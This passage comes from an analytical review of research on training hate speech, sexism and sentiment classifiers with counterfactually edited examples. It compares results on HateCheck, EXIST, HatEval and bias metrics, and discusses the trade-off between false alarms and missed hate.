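| Harmless use of a word that can be a slur | 63.3% | Harmless use of a word that can name a group |
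| Hate with spaces between the letters | 74.0% | Misspelling with added spaces |
| Abuse of a person, not of a group | 84.6% | Personal abuse |
| Abuse of an object | 95.4% | Negativity against objects |

Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found 21 texts that also appear in HateCheck, or 0.05% of their dataset. This means there was little direct copying, but a model can still benefit from training on similar sentences. In round 2, some annotators had also inserted different groups into fixed templates, much as HateCheck does, before the researchers banned this. Two of the researchers, Vidgen and Waseem, worked on both projects.

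HateCheck also resembles the training data in form. Röttger and colleagues made every harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so HateCheck consists largely of edited texts. It comes from a different source than the training data, but the two differ less than Amazon reviews do from edited IMDb reviews. Both teams also point out that a good score shows only that a model lacks certain weaknesses, not that it is good at detecting hate in general.

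HateCheck is still useful for finding faults. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used it to test three general language models without giving them any training examples. All three did worst on texts that quote hate to denounce it. Llama-3 got 94% of these wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

### Emoji

In *Hatemoji*, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), ten annotators tried to trick a model already trained on all four earlier rounds, this time with hate expressed partly in emoji. Over three more rounds they produced 5,912 entries, half of them edits. For each edit, they either swapped the emoji or slightly changed the text, and kept the other the same.

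At first, the model misclassified more than 60% of the original entries. One round of retraining, with about 2,000 entries, lowered that share by 24 points and raised the F1 score on emoji texts from 0.49 to 0.77. Performance on texts without emoji fell by only about one point. The next two rounds brought no further improvement. In the English text data, too, nearly all the improvement came from the first batch of a new kind of example. Kirk and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from the edits.

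Results on their own test suite, HatemojiCheck, suggest where the edits helped. When a friendly emoji replaced a threatening one in a sentence about a protected group, the old model recognised the result as harmless 42% of the time and the retrained models 73 to 77%. The retrained models did much worse when the emoji was missing. After one round, the model caught 99% of sentences made hateful by an emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman" followed by a disgusted face, but it correctly classified only 45% of the harmless versions without the emoji.

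Every entry had to contain an emoji, so no training pair showed the effect of removing it. Joshi and He had found the same kind of gap in training data for natural language inference.

*Labels or Input?* (2025) extends the idea to hateful memes by automatically generating harmless versions of them, and reports better F1. It does not generate hateful versions of harmless memes.

### German, with the edits measured separately

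Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, came closer to isolating the edits. They collected their German dataset of 10,996 entries in four rounds, each using a different method. Annotators first invented texts freely, then checked German translations of the English entries by Vidgen and colleagues, and then reviewed newspaper sentences that the model had wrongly flagged. In round 4, they made 1,253 edits to earlier entries that the model had misclassified or classified with low confidence.

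Adding all four rounds to older German data raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points, both on the dataset's own test and on the German part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022). The German part has 27 groups of cases and leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that can also be slurs. The retrained model still scored slightly lower than GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt on the dataset's own test, at 0.82 against 0.83.

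To compare the rounds, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from one round at a time. The table gives accuracy on German HateCheck before the addition (in %) and the change after it (in percentage points).

| German HateCheck test | Before | 800 free inventions | 800 news sentences | 800 from the editing round | 800 from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral mention of a protected group | 35.7 | +46.4 | +45.0 | +57.9 | +55.0 |
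| Harmless: negated hate | 24.3 | +30.7 | +38.6 | +55.0 | +55.0 |
| Harmless: quoting hate to denounce it | 29.0 | +13.5 | +25.8 | +36.8 | +52.9 |
| Hateful: direct threat | 93.6 | −7.9 | −27.1 | −37.9 | −7.1 |
| Hateful: negated positive statement | 82.9 | −5.7 | −19.3 | −35.0 | +2.9 |
| Hateful: implicit derogation | 74.5 | −3.4 | −31.0 | −30.3 | +3.4 |
| All tests | 76.8 | +2.8 | −2.1 | +1.3 | +9.8 |

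Training on the edited entries greatly reduced false alarms but made the model miss far more hate. It recognised only 56% of direct threats, down from 94%. The net gain over all tests was 1.3 points, less than the gain from freely invented entries. Training on a mixture of entries from all rounds kept most of the benefit on harmless texts and lost much less on hateful ones.

The news sentences were almost all harmless, so one would expect them to make the model reluctant to flag anything. The editing round was only 61% harmless, yet its losses on hateful tests were often as large or larger, so the share of harmless texts doesn't fully explain the losses. A likelier reason is that the editing sample contained edits without their originals, most of which were in earlier rounds. A harmless edit keeps much of the wording of a hateful text, and without the hateful version beside it, a model may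 learn that such wording is harmless. The linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on edited film reviews alone similarly did badly on the originals.

So this tests the effect of training on edits, but not of training on originals and their edits together. In the English project, where the training data included both, accuracy on hateful HateCheck cases rose slightly instead of falling.

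### A random day on Twitter

None of these tests uses ordinary posts in their natural proportions. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available classifiers on random samples of tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets labelled by annotators for each of eight languages. It measured average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks hateful texts above harmless ones. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of hateful texts in the sample.

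| Classifier | HateCheck in its language | Random tweets | Hateful share of those tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (English) | 98.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Perspective (English) | 95.1% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Goldzycher and colleagues' model (German) | 97.2% | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Perspective (German) | 96.0% | 18.8% | 1.0% |

M4's 4.2% is about ten times better than chance, so the drop from 98.7% partly reflects how rare hate is. But M4 also had the best HateCheck score of the six English systems and came fourth when they were tested on the same tweets. That order is uncertain because the English sample had only about 80 hateful tweets, but nothing suggests that M4's lead on HateCheck carried over. The German model did keep its lead, and the next best public German classifier reached only 8.5%.

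Different definitions of hate explain part of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, and these were common in the English sample, but the annotators who wrote M4's training data had no political groups on their list. The definitions can't explain everything, because political hate made up 66% of the German total and the German training data covered only marginalised groups.

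Across languages, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Many of the highest-ranked neutral tweets mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, and changing a few letters would have made several of them hateful.

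## One protocol applied to sentiment, sexism and hate speech

The results for film reviews, sexist tweets and hate speech come from studies that differ in how many edits went into training, which classifiers the researchers used, and whether the test texts were also edits. Sen and colleagues tested all three tasks in one experiment. They used only existing edits, taken from Kaushik and colleagues for sentiment, Samory and colleagues for sexism, and Vidgen and colleagues for hate speech.

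### The set-up

For each task, one classifier was trained on originals alone and another on a mixture of originals and edits. Both classifiers got the same number of texts, so the comparison tested the effect of replacing originals with edits. With a total of 1,700 film reviews, for example, the second classifier would get 850 originals and 850 edits. The experiment used both BERT and logistic regression.

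Edits also made up half of the hate speech mixture. They made up a quarter of the sexism mixture, as in the experiment by Samory and colleagues, because the sexism edits changed labels in only one direction.

The test sets contained no edited texts, so learning the editors' habits couldn't raise a classifier's score. Each classifier was tested on held-out originals from the same source as its training data and on one outside dataset. The outside texts for sentiment were tweets, and those for hate speech came from HatEval, a 2019 contest on detecting hate against immigrants and women on Twitter.

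For sexism they came from EXIST, a contest that Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of EXIST 2021*, describe in detail. The organisers searched Twitter for 109 English expressions, many of them ones that people use to belittle women, and kept the 93 that turned up enough tweets. Five crowdworkers then labelled each tweet. BERT's macro F1 scores were:

| Task | Share of edits in the mixture | In-domain, originals only | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, originals only | Out-of-domain, with edits |
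|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 25% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 50% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

All three tasks showed a loss in-domain and a gain out-of-domain, but the size of the gain relative to the loss varied a lot. BERT lost 4 points in-domain and gained 2 out-of-domain on sentiment, lost 5 and gained 3 on hate speech, and lost 3 and gained 10 on sexism.

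Some of the in-domain loss comes from the experimental design. The classifier trained with edits had half as many originals as the one it was compared with, or three-quarters as many for sexism, so it had fewer examples from which to learn the source's vocabulary. A team that already has edits would normally add them to its originals rather than discard any. When Kaushik and colleagues did that with 19,000 film reviews, BERT did no worse on the original test.

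The 0.98 for hate speech is high for a dataset in which annotators wrote many entries to fool a classifier, apparently because the test set excludes the edits. Without them, few test texts have a near-copy with the opposite label, so a classifier can get almost everything right from vocabulary that wouldn't separate such a pair. The models that Vidgen and colleagues trained never scored above 0.79 on the tests from round 2 onwards, but half of the texts in those tests were edits. If this explanation is right, much of BERT's drop to 0.93 came from losing the benefit of cues that the edits are supposed to devalue. The drop still matters to anyone whose posts resemble the training data, since the error more than tripled.

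### Synonyms and names

Sen and colleagues also replaced words in the test texts with synonyms and swapped one name for another, which should not change the label. On these altered texts, the classifiers trained with edits did no better than those trained on originals.

For synonyms, this is to be expected, because every training pair contains a small change that flips the label and none contains a small change that preserves it. A classifier can learn from such pairs that replacing "gripping" with "dull" changes the sentiment of a film review, but it has to learn from pretraining or ordinary examples that "gripping" and "absorbing" are interchangeable.

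The result for names is more surprising. Editors usually keep a name in both versions, so it should lose its value as a cue, as "horror" did, and swapping it should matter less. Perhaps most names had too little weight to begin with for this to show up in a score. "Robustness" covers at least two abilities, doing well on posts from elsewhere and giving the same answer when the wording changes harmlessly. Label-changing edits improved only the first.

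### Two types of edit

Sen and colleagues separated two kinds of edits to find out which accounts for the effect of counterfactual augmentation. Construct-driven edits change the words that express the sexism or hate, while construct-agnostic edits make other changes, such as adding "not".

A program sorted the edits by comparing each original with its edited copy and looking up the added or removed words in word lists. An edit counted as construct-driven if it added or removed a listed word. For sexism the list contains gender words, and for hate speech it contains identity terms, meaning names and slurs for groups. In a check of 100 edits, the program had classified 89 correctly.

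Most of the sexism edits counted as construct-driven under this method, but the hate speech editors worked differently. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, the 2022 follow-up by the same group, reports that 55% of the hate speech edits changed an affect word, a word expressing a positive or negative feeling. Such an edit can turn an attack on a group into praise of it without changing the group's name.

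Word lists are a crude way to decide whether an edit addresses sexism, even when the program applies them correctly. The instructions from Samory and colleagues gave workers two ways to make "women are usually not as smart as men" non-sexist. They could delete "not", which the lists treat as a change of negation, or replace "smart" with "tall", which changes neither a gender word nor a negation. Neither edit counts as construct-driven, although both remove the claim that makes the sentence sexist. Replacing "women" with "beginners" would count, though it keeps the claim and changes only whom it is about.

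Sen and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on construct-driven edits, construct-agnostic edits, and an equal mixture of both. Training on construct-driven edits or the mixture worked better than training on construct-agnostic edits alone. A benefit from mixing would be consistent with what Joshi and He found for sentence inference.

But this comparison was small. There were few of the rarer edits, so edits made up only 10 to 20% of the training data, and Sen and colleagues didn't run it for sentiment. The ranking of the edit types also varies. In the follow-up, construct-driven edits gave the best F1 for sexism on HateCheck's cases about women, while for hate speech the mixture did no worse than construct-driven edits. On outside tweets that mention women or minorities, no type was clearly ahead. It seems safe to conclude that training with negations as the only edits works poorly,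 but not that editors should concentrate on gender words.

### Which words gained weight

The usual explanation for gains on outside data is that edits make a classifier rely less on spurious features and more on core ones. Sen and colleagues tested this by counting how many of each classifier's most influential words, up to the top 20, were core features. The word weights of logistic regression show each word's influence directly, but for a network such as BERT, researchers need an explanation method to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

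The count depends on which words are treated as core features. Sen and colleagues again used word lists to identify them: affect words for sentiment, gender words for sexism, and identity terms for hate speech. By this measure, the classifiers trained with edits relied more on core features and less on spurious ones.

The weights that Samory and colleagues had published for their sexism classifier show how such a count works. These are the five words that counted most strongly towards "sexist" when logistic regression trained on the older tweets:

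| Rank | Originals only | Weight | With edits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sexist | 3.83 | sexist | 4.57 |
| 2 | girl | 2.94 | girl | 3.28 |
| 3 | rt | 2.89 | women | 3.19 |
| 4 | man | 2.05 | man | 2.80 |
| 5 | not | 1.80 | girls | 1.63 |

Two of the five words on the left are gender words, compared with four of the five on the right, so the classifier's use of core features has doubled when measured by word list. The word "rt", which only marks a retweet, no longer appears, which is a clear improvement.

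The rise of "women" is harder to interpret. One-sided editing makes gender words rarer in the non-sexist texts, so any classifier trained on the edited data would give them more weight, whether or not it detected sexism any better. Because the test defines gender words as core features, it counts this added weight as learning more core features. The result would have been the same if gender words had been the most misleading cue in the data.

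Gender words sometimes seem to be artefacts of the data. Samory and colleagues had pointed out that a rule that flags every text with a gender word does well on the older tweets because of how earlier researchers collected them. The next paper therefore defined a core feature by the same words that had served as evidence of an artefact.

The problem is much smaller for sentiment. When a reviewer calls a film dull, the word "dull" expresses the verdict, so a classifier should give it weight. In a sexist tweet, the word "women" names the people the tweet is about, and the sexism is in what the writer says about them. Identity terms other than slurs play the same role in hate speech. Treating affect words, gender words and identity terms all as "core" hides this difference.

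Sen and colleagues also tried defining core features without the lists. They used *pivot words*, a term from research on moving classifiers between datasets, for words that behave the same way in both datasets. By this measure, the advantage of the classifiers trained with edits was much smaller, and for hate speech it was partly reversed. The outside scores in the first table are better evidence than either count because they don't depend on how core features are defined. They show that the classifiers changed in some useful way for all three tasks, but the word counts don't establish what changed.

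### Whether sexism really gains the most

Sexism detection gained ten points, against two and three for the other tasks, which suggests that edits suit it especially well. That would be surprising, because the sexism classifier had the smallest share of edits and they ran in one direction only. Also, changing one word is often enough to make a sexist tweet harmless, and in sentence inference such small edits had coincided with poor results.

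BERT improved most on sexism, even relative to how much room each task left for improvement. Without edits, its macro F1 was 0.56 for sexism, barely better than the score of about 0.50 from random guessing on two classes of similar size, and 0.83 for sentiment. With edits, it closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0 for sexism, 12% for sentiment and 8% for hate speech.

A perfect score is not a realistic target on these datasets, however. The best English entry in the EXIST contest had an F1 of 0.77 on the contest's own test posts, although its makers could train on EXIST tweets. For HatEval, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, give 0.71 as the best published result. These scores change the comparison:

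| Outside dataset | Coin flip | BERT, originals only | BERT with edits | Best result with other methods | Share of the gap closed by edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST (sexism) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 | nearly half |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | nearly two-fifths |

By this comparison, the two tasks gained by similar amounts. The comparison is rough because the contest entries were tested on different EXIST posts from those Sen and colleagues used, and because HatEval is a peculiar dataset. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on HatEval's own training tweets, and it scored 0.56 on the test tweets. Training it on 36 hate speech datasets raised that to 0.57. BERT scored higher than both after training on invented entries from a different project, and with edits it matched GPT5-mini, which scored 0.67. Because training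 on HatEval's own data helps so little, a three-point gain on its test is weak evidence about hate speech detection in general.

The ranking of the tasks also depends on the classifier. The follow-up gives macro F1 scores for the outside tweets that contain a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech):

| Task and classifier | Originals only | With edits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
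| Sexism, BERT | 0.57 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.60 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.58 | 18 |

With logistic regression, the hate speech score rose 18 points, more than three times as much as the sexism score. But it started very low, because without edits the classifier missed 93% of the hateful tweets in this group. The low starting score makes the gain less impressive, and the same is true of BERT's 10-point gain for sexism.

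The training data and the EXIST test data also define sexism differently. The EXIST organisers counted a tweet as sexist even if it only reports sexism. ODESIA's task page, *Sexism identification*, includes any tweet that "describes a sexist situation or criticizes a sexist behaviour". Under the codebook for the training data, raters were to mark a text's content as not sexist if it is "not a direct statement of sexist opinion". If a woman tweets that her boss thinks women can't do maths, her tweet is sexist under the test definition but not under the training definition.

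A classifier that had learned the training definition perfectly would get her tweet wrong, while one that flagged every tweet that mentions gender would get it right. EXIST also has a category for sexual propositions and harassment, which contains 344 of its 1,636 sexist English training tweets and doesn't clearly fit any of the codebook's four kinds of sexist content. These mismatches probably help explain why BERT started so low. They also mean some of the 10 points could come from relying more on gender words, which the one-sided edits encourage.

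Counts from two later papers allow a rough check. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the size of both outside datasets, and the follow-up gives the number of tweets in each that contain a gender word or identity term.

| Outside dataset and word list | Harmful tweets with a listed word | Harmless tweets with a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| EXIST, gender words | 1,178 of 1,636 (72%) | 1,046 of 1,800 (58%) |
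| HatEval, identity terms | 625 of 1,260 (50%) | 865 of 1,740 (50%) |

A gender word weakly predicts sexism in EXIST, but an identity term doesn't predict hate in HatEval, because such terms are equally common in both classes. If edits made classifiers rely more on these words in both tasks, this would help on EXIST but not on HatEval. The gain would then be larger for sexism even if the sexism edits were no better than the hate speech edits.

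The presence of a gender word can't fully explain these scores, though. By these counts, the rule that flags every text with a gender word would score 0.56 on EXIST, the same as BERT without edits. BERT with edits reached 0.66, so it must have used more than that cue. Edits also raised BERT's score from 0.57 to 0.65 on tweets that all contain a gender word, where the cue can't separate sexist from harmless tweets. However, the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged more than doubled.

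The gain for sexism therefore looks real. It also extends beyond EXIST, since the 2023 paper found that human-written edits helped on nearly all of its outside datasets for both sexism and hate speech. The evidence that sexism gains more than hate speech is much weaker, because it comes from one classifier and one outside dataset per task, and relying on the cue that one-sided editing strengthens happens to improve scores on the sexism dataset.

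## False alarms on harmless mentions of women and minorities

Training with edits helped BERT find more of the sexist tweets in EXIST, but it also flagged far more harmless tweets. Sen, Samory and two colleagues examined these false alarms in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. A moderation system that treats the word "women" as a sign of sexism may hide a post in which a woman announces a new job or reports harassment. Sen and her colleagues note that commercial systems already flag and delete many tweets by activists.

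### How edits can turn "women" into a warning sign

Three invented sentences show how this can happen.

| Sentence | Mentions women | Contains an insult | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are useless | yes | yes | sexist |
| Printers are useless | no | yes | harmless |
| Women are brilliant | yes | no | harmless |

An editor can make the first sentence harmless by changing its target, as in the second sentence, or by changing the insult, as in the third. Changing the target is a construct-driven edit. If every training pair changed only the target, "useless" would appear under both labels and "women" only under "sexist". A classifier could then get every pair right by flagging any text that mentions women. It would not need to learn that "useless" matters too, which is the problem Joshi and He described for sentence inference. This shortcut fails on pairs in which only the insult changes.

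Ordinary harmless texts that mention women also work against the shortcut, but the sexism training mixture contained only about half as many. One would expect the sexism classifier to raise more false alarms, since most sexism edits changed a gender word, while many hate speech edits turned attacks into praise.

### Two tests

The classifiers were of the same kind as in the 2021 experiment. For the first test, Sen and colleagues kept only the outside tweets that contain a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). The second test was HateCheck. The hate speech classifiers got the whole suite, and the sexism classifiers got the 509 about women, of which 373 are sexist and 136 harmless. BERT's error rates were:

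| Task and test | False positive rate, originals only | False positive rate, with edits | False negative rate, originals only | False negative rate, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside tweets | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech, outside tweets | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

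Except for hate speech on HateCheck, the edits led to more false alarms and fewer misses. Logistic regression showed this pattern in all four comparisons. On the HateCheck cases about women, its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

False alarms also increased on familiar data. On held-out texts from the training source that contain a gender word, BERT's false positive rate for sexism rose from 0.21 to 0.41. It missed fewer sexist texts there too, but its false negative rate fell only from 0.17 to 0.09.

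On HateCheck, BERT trained with counterfactual edits raised fewer false alarms and missed less hate speech than BERT trained without them. Sen and colleagues found that the cases only the classifier trained without edits got wrong included praise of minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". This fits the hate speech data, because training on many attacks edited into praise should teach a classifier that naming a group isn't enough to make a text hateful.

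This good result may not hold for real posts, because HateCheck closely resembles the hate speech training data. On outside tweets, the same classifier flagged more harmless posts than before.

### Mixing the kinds of edit

Sen and colleagues also measured false alarms separately for each type of edit and for the equal mixture. Classifiers trained on construct-driven edits had the highest false positive rates for both tasks on HateCheck and for hate speech on outside tweets. For hate speech on HateCheck, the mixture reduced the false positive rate without lowering F1.

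The mixture produced fewer false positives than construct-driven edits, but more than training without edits. On held-out sexism texts with a gender word, BERT's false positive rate was 0.21 with no edits, 0.25 with the mixture, 0.27 with construct-agnostic edits and 0.29 with construct-driven ones. The corresponding rates for hate speech, in the same order, were 0.00, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.08, but that test had only 40 harmless texts, so the mixture and the construct-driven edits differ by about two texts.

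It's also unclear why the mixture helps. Variety itself may matter, as the three sentences above suggest, but the mixture also contained half as many construct-driven edits, because edits made up a fifth of the training data in each of these comparisons. Using fewer construct-driven edits might have lowered the false positive rate even without variety.

### How much of the gain is just more flagging

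The calculations here are this reference's own, based on the published error rates. The outside sexism test has 1,178 sexist tweets and 1,046 harmless ones, which gives these approximate counts for BERT:

| | Originals only | With edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets caught | 424 | 789 | +365 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 167 | 387 | +220 |
| All tweets flagged | 591 | 1,176 | +585 |

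BERT flagged about twice as many tweets as sexist after training with edited examples. Flagging more tweets catches more sexism even if the classifier picks the extra ones at random, so the 365 additional sexist tweets it caught don't by themselves show that it got better at telling sexist tweets from non-sexist ones.

A simple correction is to subtract both error rates from 1. A classifier that flags a random share *q* of all tweets has a false positive rate of *q* and a false negative rate of 1 − *q*, so the result is 0 however much it flags. A perfect classifier gets 1. For BERT on the outside tweets:

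- originals only: 1 − 0.16 − 0.64 = 0.20
- with edits: 1 − 0.37 − 0.33 = 0.30

By this measure, BERT got better at separating sexist from harmless tweets. On HateCheck's cases about women, however, the result is 0.11 without edits and 0.10 with them. With edits, BERT flagged 56% of these cases instead of 40%, but was no better at picking out the sexist ones. Because only 136 of the cases are harmless, the 0.11 and 0.10 each have a standard error of about 0.05, so the test could have missed a small gain or loss.

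Even the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 may overstate the improvement. BERT gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises false alarms and reduces misses, which can change the result of the subtraction even though the classifier still ranks the texts in the same order. Suppose the scores of sexist and harmless tweets follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold of the classifier trained on originals were lowered until it also flagged 37% of the harmless tweets, it would catch about 62% of the sexist ones, for a result of 0.25. Under that assumption, lowering the threshold would achieve half of the improvement without any edits.

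More than half of these outside tweets are sexist, but the share would be far lower on a real platform. If 1% of posts that mention women were sexist and the error rates stayed the same, the edits would make BERT flag 31 more sexist posts and 2,079 more harmless ones in every 10,000 such posts. That is about 67 extra false alarms for each additional sexist post caught.

### Measures that need no threshold

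AUC, the usual measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how much the ranking improved. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Sen and colleagues reported only F1 and the two error rates.

A single AUC isn't enough to detect this kind of bias, though. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, simulated a toxicity classifier that gives higher scores to comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each group of comments but 0.79 when the groups were combined, because harmless comments with "short" outranked many toxic ones from the other groups. They proposed a measure calculated on each group's comments mixed with a general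 sample. Some of the same researchers later found that this measure gives unreliable comparisons when the groups have different shares of toxic comments.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed several separate measures, including three kinds of AUC. The EXIST counts given earlier show what each would compare for sexism:

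| Measure | Abusive texts | Harmless texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1,178 with a gender word | 1,046 with a gender word | Poor separation among texts that mention gender |
| Background positive, subgroup negative | 458 without a gender word | 1,046 with a gender word | False alarms on harmless mentions of gender |
| Background negative, subgroup positive | 1,178 with a gender word | 754 without a gender word | Misses among sexist texts that mention gender |

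If the edits help BERT distinguish sexist from harmless texts, subgroup AUC should rise. If they mainly make BERT rely more on gender words, the AUC that compares harmless texts with a gender word to sexist texts without one should fall. Both could happen at once. The calculation needs only the classifiers' scores on the whole EXIST test set, so it would take little extra work for anyone who retrains them.

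### Swapping the group and keeping the label

To reduce false alarms on identity words, researchers also use edits that change the group but keep the label. For example, they turn "Women are brilliant" into "Men are brilliant" and label both harmless. These edits are often called counterfactual too, but unlike label-changing edits, they train a classifier to treat the changed word as irrelevant to the label.

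Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit had found that their toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their Wikipedia discussion data but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so well over half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic.

Dixon and colleagues swapped identity words only in their test sentences, which they made by inserting different groups into templates. To reduce bias, they expanded the training data with 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used the affected words harmlessly, until the share of toxic texts for each word matched the overall share. This reduced the differences in false positive rate between identity words by 29%, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't reduce them. AUC on ordinary comments was almost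 unchanged, at 0.959 compared with 0.960. Adding new harmless mentions of women might help the sexism classifiers in the same way, since the edits had displaced many of those in their training data.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) augmented the sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection. A classifier trained on these tweets had labeled "You are a good woman" sexist. For every tweet with a gender word, they added a copy to the training data with the genders swapped and the label unchanged. On template sentences, this cut the measured difference in false positive rates between male and female words from 0.263 to 0.104 for one network and from 0.254 to 0.040 for another. AUC on the original test data fell by less than 0.01 in both cases.

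A smaller difference between groups doesn't have to mean fewer false alarms, as an invented example shows. Each swap turns "woman" into "man" or the reverse:

| Word | Sexist texts before | Harmless texts before | Share sexist before | Sexist texts after | Harmless texts after | Share sexist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 60 | 40 | 60% | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| man | 10 | 40 | 20% | 70 | 80 | 47% |

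Swapping "woman" and "man" in the training data makes "woman" a weaker sign of sexism and "man" a stronger one, so the two become equally strong signs of sexism rather than neutral words. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the two networks still separated abusive from harmless template sentences poorly after the swaps, with AUCs of 0.676 and 0.657.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared three ways of making toxicity scores less dependent on the group mentioned. *Blindness* replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. *Augmentation* adds swapped copies to the training data. *Logit pairing* adds a penalty during training whenever a text *x* and its swapped copy *x′* get different raw scores *g*:

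total loss = ordinary loss + λ · |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|

The larger λ is, the more strongly training pushes the two scores together. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores for four sentences that begin "Some people are" and differ only in the last word:

| Last word | No treatment | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
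| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Blindness gave all four harmless sentences the same score, but that score, 0.61, was too high. Augmentation, the closest of the three methods to adding edited pairs, left the sentence with "gay" at 0.82. On short harmless comments, augmentation reduced the average score difference caused by swapping identity words only from 0.140 to 0.127, while logit pairing reduced it to 0.002. For identity words that weren't swapped in training, logit pairing reduced the difference only from 0.091 to 0.076.

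Overall AUC hardly changed, but the methods that reduced the differences most produced fewer false alarms on comments with identity words and missed more toxic ones. Label-changing edits mostly had the opposite effect in the experiments by Sen and colleagues.

Some of those misses happened because a swap can change the correct label. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" normally isn't, so a classifier that has to score them equally will get one wrong. Compared with the untreated classifier, the one trained with strong logit pairing newly missed 83 toxic comments that contained an identity word and newly caught 20. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 would have needed a different label if they had named a different group. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem, because the classifier still learned to treat the identity words as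 nearly interchangeable.

### Mixed results in Dutch

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tried four ways of making swaps in 2,649 posts that mention a social group. One method replaced words from a dictionary, and another kept only swaps that a language model rated at least as likely as the original sentence. The other two used a large language model to make the swap, one with a list of groups to choose from and one without. Bauer and colleagues then fine-tuned a Dutch version of BERT on each resulting set.

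The test used 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates, each filled with 85 group terms. The first two columns of numbers below show how much the predicted label depended on the group, and the last column shows how much error rates differed between categories of groups. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Training | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
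| No swaps | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Language model, with list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

After augmentation, the group mentioned in a harmless sentence had almost no effect on the classifier, but in toxic sentences it had more effect than before. Bauer and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic swaps caused it. They found many such swaps, including sentences about "coming out as young" and a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "making someone black", in which a language model changed the colour to white.

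A simpler explanation is that the classifier now flagged fewer posts. In the ordinary test data, it flagged only 80 to 81% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and correctly left at least 81% of acceptable posts unflagged, up from 72%. If a classifier flags a toxic template for a share *p* of the groups, two randomly chosen groups get different labels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is zero when the classifier flags the template for every group, and it grows as *p* falls towards one half. The untreated classifier may therefore have looked fair on toxic sentences because it flagged nearly all of them.

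### Newer data and newer models

Swapping words in real posts leaves most of their stereotyped wording in place. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to generate about 364,000 posts, with each group appearing equally often under every label and with every kind of insult or threat. As a result, neither a group's name nor its pairing with a particular insult predicts the label. Many of the combinations are deliberately implausible.

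One test measured how well a model with 9 billion parameters recognised threats. After training on real posts, the model scored 73.8 on real posts but only 56.6 on balanced ones. After training on a sample of the balanced posts, it scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on balanced ones. These scores don't show how often a harmless mention of a group would cause a false alarm.

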